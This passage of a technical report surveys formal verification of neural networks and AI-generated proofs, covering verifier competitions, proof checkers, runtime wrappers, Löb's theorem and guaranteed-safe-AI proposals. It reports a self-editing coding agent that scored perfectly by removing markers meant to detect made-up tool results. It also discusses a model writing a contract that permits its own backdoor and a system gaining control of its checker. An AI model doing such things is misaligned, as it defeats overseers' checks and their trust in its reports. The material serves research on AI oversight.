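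| Road signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Networks inside databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 | 0 | 0 |

The collision-avoidance networks are a standard test, and some of their properties originally took days to verify. Three tools now solve all 186 problems with a time limit of under two minutes per problem.

Verifiers can do less than VGG-16's 138 million weights suggest, because some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The transformers are a better guide to modern systems, since language models have the same basic design. But the transformers' creators cut them down to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The language model that Ma and colleagues trained to write Dafny proofs has 35 billion weights, roughly 460,000 times as many as these transformers.

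Training a network to be provably robust makes it easier to verify but less accurate. Another group of problems comes from image classifiers trained this way. With ε = 2/255, the best of them classifies 85% of test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for only 60%. With ε = 8/255, the most accurate one classifies 58% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 35%.

### Making a verifier show its work

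A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. A claim that none exists is much harder to check, and the competition penalises such a claim only if some tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proving all 200 properties and came first, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. The creators of these problems had removed those with easily found counterexamples, so a false claim would probably go unnoticed. ACT's results on these problems may be correct, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

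Another tool, SobolBox, runs the network on many inputs and reports a property as true if the outputs appear to rule out a violation. Its author acknowledges that these answers are unsound, but 204 of them earned full points. The winning tool had one answer marked wrong.

Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems, but nobody has proved it correct.

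Rounding also causes errors. Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but the network runs on floating-point numbers. George and colleagues cite work from 2020 that used this difference to find inputs on which "verified" networks failed. For the same reason, Ladner and colleagues had to write special rules for counterexamples that are valid only up to a tiny rounding error.

A verifier can avoid most of these doubts by producing a proof. For the small network with ε = 0.3, a counterexample would need x₂ ≥ 0.7 and 2x₂ − 1 ≤ 0. Doubling the first inequality gives 2x₂ ≥ 1.4, but the second gives 2x₂ ≤ 1, a contradiction. The proof consists of the multipliers for the two inequalities, 2 and 1. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

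*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how the verifier Marabou produces proofs that can be checked separately. When Marabou splits a problem according to whether a ReLU is active, it records the split in a tree. At the end of each branch, it attaches multipliers that combine the branch's linear constraints into a contradiction. A checker confirms that the tree starts from the original question and then checks every branch. If a rounding error leads Marabou to a wrong conclusion, the check fails.

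The first checker was written in C++ and used floating-point numbers, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) therefore rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover, and proved results it depends on, including the use of the Farkas lemma. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls this the first certified checker of its kind and argues that other verifiers need one too. The competition doesn't yet require proofs, but its organisers name this as a long-term goal.

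### Proofs about the surrounding program

One can sometimes prove what matters without knowing anything about the network. Suppose a network guesses the quotient and remainder, and an ordinary program checks the guess:

```
{ x ≥ 0 and y > 0 }
(q, r) := network(x, y);
if x ≠ q·y + r or r < 0 or r ≥ y then
    (q, r) := divide(x, y)
{ x = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y }
```

The proof treats the network's answer as an arbitrary pair of numbers. If the test is true, the postcondition follows from the contract of `divide`. If it is false, the guess already satisfies the postcondition. The proof remains valid if someone replaces the network with a better one or with random numbers. It assumes only that the call to the network ends and changes nothing except `q` and `r`.

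People call the code around the network a wrapper. Lean's kernel plays this part for a language model that writes proofs.

In a machine that moves, the wrapper has to act before anything goes wrong, so it needs an invariant. For example, a car that drives towards a fixed wall at speed v and can brake at 5 m/s² needs v²/10 metres to stop, so the invariant is that the distance d to the wall is at least v²/10. Every half-second, a network proposes an acceleration. A monitor calculates whether the invariant would still hold after half a second at that acceleration, and if not, it brakes fully instead.

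At 20 m/s the car needs 40 metres to stop. If the wall is 45 metres away and the network's output would keep the speed constant, then after half a second the car would be 35 metres from the wall and still need 40 to stop, so the monitor brakes instead. After half a second of braking, the speed is 17.5 m/s, the wall is 35.625 metres away, and the car needs 30.625 metres to stop. The margin is still 5 metres. Full braking always preserves the margin, which proves that the car never hits the wall, whatever the network's output.

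The theorem has several limits:

- It assumes that the brakes achieve 5 m/s², which they won't on ice.
- It assumes that d is correct. If d comes from a second network that looks at camera images, an error there can cause a crash that the monitor can't prevent.
- It says nothing about how well the car drives. A car that never moves also satisfies it.

A wrapper also needs a test it can compute and a safe action to fall back on. A wrapper around a language model that makes payments can guarantee that the total never exceeds €100 a day, but not that the user wanted each payment. It can block every message that contains a given password, but the model might still reveal the password by describing it.

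If no simple fallback exists, one can try to prove the network and its surroundings correct together. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved all 80 problems about whether a network keeps a small drone stable. But these problems represent the drone's motion with a small network trained to approximate the real physics, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that approximation is accurate.

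In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that people need not deploy powerful networks directly. A network can instead write an ordinary program together with a proof, as in most of the projects described earlier, and only the program has to run. For division, this is clearly better than a wrapper, but nobody has an ordinary program that recognises objects in photographs nearly as well as a network does.

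### Why "recognises a pedestrian" is hard to specify

A postcondition for a pedestrian detector would have to state which images contain a pedestrian. An image is a list of numbers, and no one knows a formula that separates the lists that show a pedestrian from those that don't. People can label examples, but a set of labelled photographs doesn't cover new ones. A second network could serve as the definition, but it would have its own errors. The image alone may not even show whether a pedestrian is present, because a life-size poster of a person can produce the same pixels as a person.

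"Answers truthfully" is even harder to specify. The postcondition would have to define what each sentence claims and then compare the claim with the world, which is not among the program's variables. This is possible for "What is 17 divided by 5?", but for "Is this bridge safe?" people would first have to agree on what counts as safe. Unlike mistakes in specifying ordinary code, these problems can't be avoided by a more careful author, because there is no correct formal version to write.

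Some researchers use a generator, a network that produces images from a few numbers, in place of the real world. In one group of competition problems, the generator produces the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. Its inputs are the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that vary the scene. The property to prove is that a second network estimates the distance correctly for every image the generator can produce from a small range of inputs. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of 21 such properties and refuted 12. These properties are stated precisely in terms of distance rather than pixels, but they cover only scenes that the generator can produce.

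The usual reply is that narrower properties can still be worth proving. Some databases use a network to predict where a record is stored. If a verifier proves that the prediction is never off by more than 100 places, ordinary code can find any record by searching at most 201 places, even if nobody has defined what a good prediction is.

The safeNLP problems apply the same idea to chatbots. EU law requires a chatbot to disclose that it is not human when someone asks. The full requirement has no formal statement, so Marco Casadio and colleagues, who created safeNLP, chose a smaller requirement. They took known ways of asking the question, generated rephrasings, and used a language model to turn each sentence into 30 numbers. For each question, they found the smallest box in this 30-dimensional space that contains its rephrasings. The property to prove is that a small network with 128 ReLUs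 classifies every point in the box as that kind of question. A wrapper could then return a fixed, honest answer whenever the network detects such a question.

There were 1,080 boxes, including those for similar problems about medical questions. α,β-CROWN proved the property for 418 and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample is a point in the box, and it may not correspond to any sentence. A user may also phrase the question in a way that falls outside every box, where the proofs do not apply.

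## Systems that verify themselves

Every example so far has relied on something that people set and the AI system could not change, such as a kernel, a contract or a wrapper. The term "self-verifying" suggests that a system could do without this. The term has at least three meanings. It can describe a model that writes a program together with its specification and proof, a proof checker that researchers have proved correct using a proof checker (perhaps even the same one), or a system that changes its own code only after proving that the change is safe.

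### One author for the contract and the code

Suppose a user asks a model for a function that divides an integer x, which may be negative, by an integer y and returns a quotient q and remainder r. The model writes the precondition y > 0 and the postcondition x = q·y + r with 0 ≤ r < y. For x = −17 and y = 5, only q = −4 and r = 3 satisfy the postcondition. The model writes a program that computes these values, and Lean accepts the proof.

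But the user wanted to replace a division in a C program, and C rounds towards zero, so −17 divided by 5 gives −3 with remainder −2. The new function disagrees with the old one whenever `x` is negative and not a multiple of `y`. If someone else had written the contract from the C standard, the model could not have proved its program correct, which would have exposed the misunderstanding. A proof only checks the program against the contract, so it cannot reveal a mistake that appears in both.

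| Mistake | Someone else writes the contract | The model writes both |
|---|---|---|
| A step of the proof doesn't follow | The kernel rejects it | The kernel rejects it |
| A slip in the code, such as the loop test r > y | No proof exists | No proof exists |
| The model misreads the request | The proof usually fails | The proof succeeds |
| The model plants a backdoor | The proof fails if the contract forbids it | The model can write a contract that permits it |

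An outside kernel is therefore still useful when one model writes everything, because it catches bad proofs and slips in the code, but it does not catch misunderstandings. The SWE-PROOF experiments are consistent with this. Claude verified nearly all its repairs against its own specifications, yet it resolved no more issues than it did without specifications.

Asking the same model for the contract and the code in separate conversations doesn't help much if the request is ambiguous. It is safer to take the contract from a source independent of the model, such as an older program, a published standard or a person who knows what the function is for.

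### Proof-carrying code

In 1997 George Necula published a design, proof-carrying code, that keeps the two jobs apart. He wanted an operating system to run small programs from strangers inside its own kernel, where a faulty program can crash the whole machine. One example is a packet filter, which picks out certain messages from the network traffic. The procedure has four steps:

1. The consumer (the operating system) publishes a safety rule. For instance, a filter may read only the current packet and write only to a small area of its own.
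2. The producer sends machine code and a proof that the code obeys the rule.
3. The consumer computes a verification condition from the code it has received.
4. A small checker confirms that the proof proves exactly this condition. The code can then run at full speed, with no further checks.

Suppose a filter reads the byte at position 23, which identifies the protocol in a common kind of packet. The verification condition then includes the claim that the packet has at least 24 bytes. If the rule guarantees packets of at least 64 bytes, the proof is trivial. A filter that reads position 100 has to test the packet's length first, because otherwise its producer can't prove that the packet is long enough.

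The consumer doesn't need to know who wrote the code or how. If an attacker alters the code on the way, the consumer computes the condition from the altered version, and the old proof normally won't prove it. If it does, the altered code also satisfies the rule.

A language model can replace the producer without any change to the design, because the design doesn't depend on the producer being honest or competent. Comparator follows the same pattern, and its challenge file serves as the consumer's rule.

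However, a rule that applies to every filter can't describe what a particular filter should do, and even a filter that discards every packet obeys it. The method works best for properties that a consumer can write down once for all programs, such as memory safety. Necula's consumer also has to trust the program that computes the conditions. Andrew Appel later proposed proving safety directly from a logical definition of the machine's instructions, as the recent projects on binaries do.

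### HOL Light inside HOL Light

The consumer's checker may be wrong too, so people have tried to prove checkers correct. John Harrison did this for HOL Light, a proof assistant with an unusually small kernel. Its logic, higher-order logic (HOL), is close to the main logic of Isabelle. *HOL in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) explains that Harrison proved the kernel sound and consistent twice, under different assumptions.

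The usual way to prove a logic consistent is to build a model, an interpretation in which all the axioms are true and every rule leads from true statements to true ones. The statement "false" is not true in the model, so no proof can end with it.

Harrison first left out HOL's axiom of infinity. Without it, a model with one individual and two truth values is enough. There are 4 functions from truth values to truth values, 16 functions from those to truth values, and so on. Each collection is finite, and ordinary HOL Light can describe them all.

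The axiom of infinity states that some function on the individuals never gives the same result twice and misses a value. Adding one to a natural number is such a function, because it never gives 0. No finite collection has such a function, so the model now has to contain infinitely many individuals, all sets of individuals, all sets of those sets, and so on. HOL has a type for each of these levels, but one cannot prove in HOL that any single type can hold them all. The formal model needs such a type because a single function has to give every expression its value, and a function in HOL has only one result type. Harrison therefore added an axiom that supplies a type larger than the collection of individuals. Whenever a set is smaller than this type, the collection of all its subsets is also smaller than the type.

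| Logic proved consistent | Logic used for the proof |
|---|---|
| HOL without infinity | HOL |
| HOL | HOL with the large type |
| HOL with the large type | Something stronger again |

The right-hand column has to keep growing because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Under this theorem, a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a computer can list its axioms. HOL with infinity includes arithmetic, so it cannot prove its own consistency.

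Benzmüller and Kirchner repeated Harrison's division in Isabelle for a simpler version of the logic, and found more precisely where extra assumptions are needed. Plain Isabelle can prove that no contradiction follows from the infinitely many statements "there are at least n individuals", one for each n, because a proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of them, and a large enough finite model makes those true. This argument doesn't work for the axiom of infinity, which is a single statement with no finite model. To go further, Benzmüller and Kirchner needed only seven assumptions about one type, though their only example of such a type comes from a much stronger set theory.

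These proofs cannot reassure someone who doubts the logic itself. If HOL contained a contradiction, HOL with an extra axiom would contain it too, and one could use it to prove anything, including that HOL is consistent. The proofs do help catch programming mistakes, because an honest attempt to prove a kernel rule sound would get stuck if a programmer had left out one of the rule's conditions.

### Candle and the running program

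Harrison's theorem is about a mathematical description of the kernel, but people run a program written in OCaml. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014), a survey by Thomas Hales, gives two ways OCaml could undermine the kernel. A feature called "object magic" defeats OCaml's type system, which is supposed to stop other code from creating theorems. OCaml also let programs change strings after creating them, so someone could prove one theorem and then edit it to state another.

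In *Steps towards Verified Implementations of HOL Light*, Myreen, Owens and Kumar reported verified versions of each kernel function. They still had to extend Harrison's soundness proof and show that the programming language protects the kernel's theorems from other code.

In *Candle*, Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar describe the finished system, a copy of HOL Light that runs as verified machine code. Its main theorem states that every fact the program exports is valid in higher-order logic. HOL Light users write tactics as small programs while the prover is running, so Candle contains a compiler for CakeML, a language designed for verified software. The theorem also covers that compiler.

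According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, the developers carried out the verification in HOL4, a separate proof assistant for nearly the same logic. Candle is therefore a checker that another checker has approved, and its users still rely on several things:

- the kernel of HOL4, which had to check the proof of the main theorem
- the formal definition of "valid in higher-order logic"
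- an explicit assumption that a large enough universe of sets exists, which takes the place of Harrison's axiom
- the model of the processor, and the processor itself

This is better than trusting an unverified kernel, because a bug in HOL4 would matter only if it had affected this one proof, while an unverified kernel could have a bug that affects any proof it checks.

### lean4lean

A proof about a proof checker can show that the program follows the rules of its logic, or that those rules never prove a false statement. The correctness proof of lean4lean, the kernel written in Lean, is about whether the program follows the rules. Its developer, Carneiro, reports in *Lean4Lean* that it checks all of Mathlib in 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the official kernel.

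In Lean, a theorem is a type and a proof is an expression of that type, so the kernel's central function works out an expression's type. Carneiro has proved that if this function returns the type A for an expression, then Lean's rules do give that expression the type A. Another function checks whether two expressions are equal by definition. The theorem guarantees that they are equal if this function returns true, but guarantees nothing if it returns false. The kernel may therefore reject a correct proof, which is inconvenient but doesn't let a false theorem through.

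The proof has large gaps. It doesn't yet cover data-type definitions, or the code that adds a new definition or theorem to those already accepted, so Carneiro has verified a checker that works with a fixed library and can't extend it. The Collatz bug was in the unfinished part on data types, so the proof could not have revealed it. The proof also assumes some general properties of Lean's rules that nobody has proved. Carneiro thought he had proved two of them in 2019, but later found an error in the argument.

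Even so, the attempt uncovered a soundness bug that testing had missed. Lean stores a number with each expression to show whether it contains variables still waiting for a value. The number has only 20 bits. If it overflowed, Lean printed an error message and continued with the value 0. Because 0 means that there are no such variables, the kernel could then skip a necessary step. Carneiro noticed this because he couldn't prove a lemma about the number. Using a variant of the bug, he could build an expression with about 17 million nested operations and derive from it that two different levels of Lean's type system were the same.

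Lean now crashes in this situation instead of continuing. But one can still prove in Lean that the stored number is always below 2²⁰, which contradicts the lemma that lean4lean needs. Carneiro has for now added that lemma as an assumption, which he calls unsound. The correctness proof therefore contains the same kind of false axiom as the first draft of Certigrad.

In 2019 Carneiro gave an argument on paper that Lean's rules themselves can never prove a false statement, provided that standard set theory remains consistent after adding any finite number of certain very large sets. Lean 4 has since added features that the argument doesn't directly cover. In *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026), the abstract of a January keynote, he wrote that nobody had yet formalised the proof. A formalised proof will also need an assumption about large sets, because Gödel's theorem applies to Lean as well.

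### Löb's theorem

For a system that changes its own code, the obstacle is a relative of Gödel's theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let T be a theory like the one in Gödel's theorem, and write □φ for the statement "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is this:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, a sensible theory can prove "if φ is provable in this theory, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it can already prove, although one would expect it to do so for every statement. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which φ is 0 = 1.

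The general case also follows from Gödel's theorem. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and let T′ be T with the extra axiom that φ is false. Then T′ proves that □φ is false, meaning that T does not prove φ. T′ also proves that if T does not prove φ, then T′ is consistent, because a contradiction in T′ would give a proof of φ in T. T′ therefore proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent theory can do. So T′ is inconsistent, and T proves φ.

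Now imagine a system A that takes an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe. It considers replacing itself with B, which follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. The replacement is itself an action, so A needs a proof that whatever B does will be safe:

1. B takes an action b only if T proves that b is safe. A can establish this by analysing B's code.
2. A needs to conclude that b is safe. For this it needs "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe".
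3. By Löb's theorem, T proves this sentence only if T already proves that b is safe.

So A can approve B in this way only if T already proves that each action B might take is safe. If T proved the sentence in step 2 for every possible action, including "delete all the backups", then T would prove that deleting all the backups is safe. The inference from step 1 to step 2 is correct if T is sound, but T can't prove it in general.

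### Machines that rewrite themselves

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the best-known design of this kind, the Gödel machine, in 2003. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own program, its surroundings and a measure of success called utility. Part of the program searches for a proof that a specific change to the machine's code would lead to higher expected utility than further searching. As soon as it finds one, the machine makes the change, which may replace the search program too. Schmidhuber argued that such a change is the best available according to the axioms, because the proof must show that making it is better than waiting for another.

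He acknowledged that, because of Gödel's theorem, the machine would miss improvements that it could not prove to be improvements. Löb's theorem shows that these include a natural kind, a successor that is mainly better at finding and using proofs. In practice, hardly any useful change to a large program can be proved to raise its expected success in the real world. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025 that edits its own code, dropped the proofs and keeps the versions that do well on programming benchmarks. This works, but it doesn't guarantee that those versions are better. In one experiment, a version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the developers used to detect made-up tool results.

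Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the obstacle in a 2013 paper on what they called tiling agents, systems that build successors like themselves. The simplest way round it is a sequence of theories that starts with T₀, where each Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ with added axioms that whatever Tₙ proves is true. A system that uses T₁₀ can then approve a successor that uses T₉, but each version can prove less than the one before, and after ten replacements the system is left with T₀ and can approve no more. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described constructions in which the sequence doesn't run out, but these had other drawbacks, and they presented them as partial solutions.

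A system with too much confidence in its successors can also go wrong. Suppose a system has to press a button eventually, but can do so at any time. Today it reasons that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't press it now. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and the button never gets pressed. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox. Löb's theorem blocks this reasoning in T, so any way around the theorem must avoid reintroducing the paradox.

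In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who is also one of Candle's developers, put part of this theory into the proof assistant HOL4. They implemented the principle "if HOL proves φ, then φ". As in Harrison's work, this required an assumption about a very large set. They used this assumption to build a model of HOL within HOL, and had to show that φ means the same inside the model as outside it. With an infinite series of such assumptions, they extended the method to systems that replace themselves. They stated theorems for an arbitrary level of the series, so that a successor can use them one level further down. They built a tool for proofs about such systems, and the replacements it can justify are only as trustworthy as the assumptions about large sets.

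### Guarantees that avoid the obstacle

The obstacle arises only when a system has to conclude that something is true because a successor will have proved it. Several useful guarantees don't need this step.

If the successor is an ordinary program, the system can prove directly how that program behaves. The proof that the division loop returns the right quotient is about numbers and doesn't depend on whether T is sound. The same is true of proofs about a new car controller or a faster compression library.

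A system can also replace its checker if the new one provably accepts nothing that the old one would have rejected. In symbols, it proves that □ₙₑᵥ φ implies □ₒₗ𝒹 φ, which is a claim about two programs and doesn't involve the truth of φ. Jared Davis's prover Milawa, from 2009, works this way, starting with a simple checker and moving through a series of more powerful ones. Before each move, Milawa needs a proof, accepted by the checker then in use, that every theorem the next one accepts also has a proof in the original system. This allows any number of replacements, but the system can never gain new axioms.

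Another possibility is to limit the length of proofs. For any fixed n, T does prove "if φ has a proof of at most n symbols, then φ is true". Either such a proof exists, and then T proves φ, or none exists, and T can prove this by checking every candidate proof, though this obvious method would take astronomically long for any realistic n.

One can also settle for probabilities. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. In a precise sense, it can rely on its own future estimates without contradiction. But it guarantees good estimates only in the long run, which is little help if an early mistake could be fatal.

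The most practical guarantee comes from stopping at the first step of the argument about A and B. A can prove that B, and every later version, will take an action only with a proof in T that the action is safe. People then add the step that T can't prove, which is that T is sound. They already believe this, or they would not have used T to check the first version.

For this reason, Löb's theorem has had no visible effect on the projects in this report's earlier sections. The agents that verified xv6 or libsignal could rewrite their programs repeatedly, but Rocq or Lean checked the result, and people decided which version of the proof assistant's kernel to run. To upgrade that kernel, people rely on tests, reviews and other kernels rather than expecting the old version to prove the new one sound. The soundness bugs of 2026 came from ordinary programming errors and were a far more immediate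 danger than Löb's theorem.

The arrangement depends on the system being unable to control the checker, which is a matter of computer security. The logical obstacle would start to matter if people also let the system choose the axioms and checkers, because then nobody would be left to supply the missing step.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to apply the same pattern to AI systems that act in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others, compares such systems with bridges, aircraft and other critical infrastructure, which have to meet high safety standards. It argues that developers of systems above certain levels of risk or capability should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in their system's safety.

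The proposal has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system satisfies the specification in the world model, and others can check this certificate. The certificate may be a complete proof, or a proof that the probability of harm is below some limit. In the earlier example of a car that drives towards a wall, the world model is the equations of motion and the strength of the brakes, and the specification is "the car never hits the wall".

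Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency started Safeguarded AI, the largest programme of this kind, in 2024, with £59 million and Dalrymple as its director. The plan was for AI systems to help experts write world models and specifications, and then to find controllers for tasks such as balancing an electricity grid, with proofs that they meet the specifications. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on a related design, in which a system that only makes predictions estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. This design relies on the accuracy of the estimate instead of a proof.

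Critics object mainly to the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has a description of the world accurate enough to make a proof much use against most of the dangers people worry about. Proving a new molecule harmless, for example, would require a model of the human body down to its chemistry, and measurements of a particular body to start from. The specification is no easier to write, because a definition of "harm" that covers everything people mean by the word faces the same difficulties as a formal definition of a pedestrian, and others.

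Supporters reply that a world model can allow a range of outcomes instead of predicting exactly what will happen, and the proof then covers all of them. If the car's brakes might achieve anything from 1 to 5 m/s², depending on ice, a proof for the whole range is valid in any weather. This is a good answer, but allowing for more outcomes leaves the system fewer permitted actions, and a model that allowed for everything would permit none. At 20 m/s the car needs 40 metres to stop with the best brakes and 200 with the worst, so allowing for the worst means keeping five times as far from every obstacle.

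A related reply is to watch for signs that the model is wrong. If the car brakes and slows down less than the model allows, it can switch to a simpler and more cautious controller. This helps when errors show up gradually and a safe fallback exists, but not when a mistake becomes visible only after the harm has happened, as with a molecule that turns out to be poisonous.

The third reply is to start with narrow tasks. Engineers already use good models of electricity grids and aircraft to make decisions that lives depend on. For systems like these, the proposal looks like an extension of existing practice, with AI doing more of the work. It is much less convincing for a general assistant that talks to millions of people, because nobody has suggested what a world model of those conversations would contain.

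The verified software of 2026 is encouraging mainly about the verifier, because it shows that AI systems can write enormous proofs, which was still reasonable to doubt in 2024. It is much weaker evidence about world models. Software is the easiest case to model because a processor's designers publish what each instruction does, and most chips behave accordingly. Nobody publishes such a description of an economy or a human body. If AI systems write those descriptions too, as the proposal expects, one author may again be responsible for the world model, the specification and the controller. If that author overlooks an effect, it will be missing from all three, and the certificate will still be valid.
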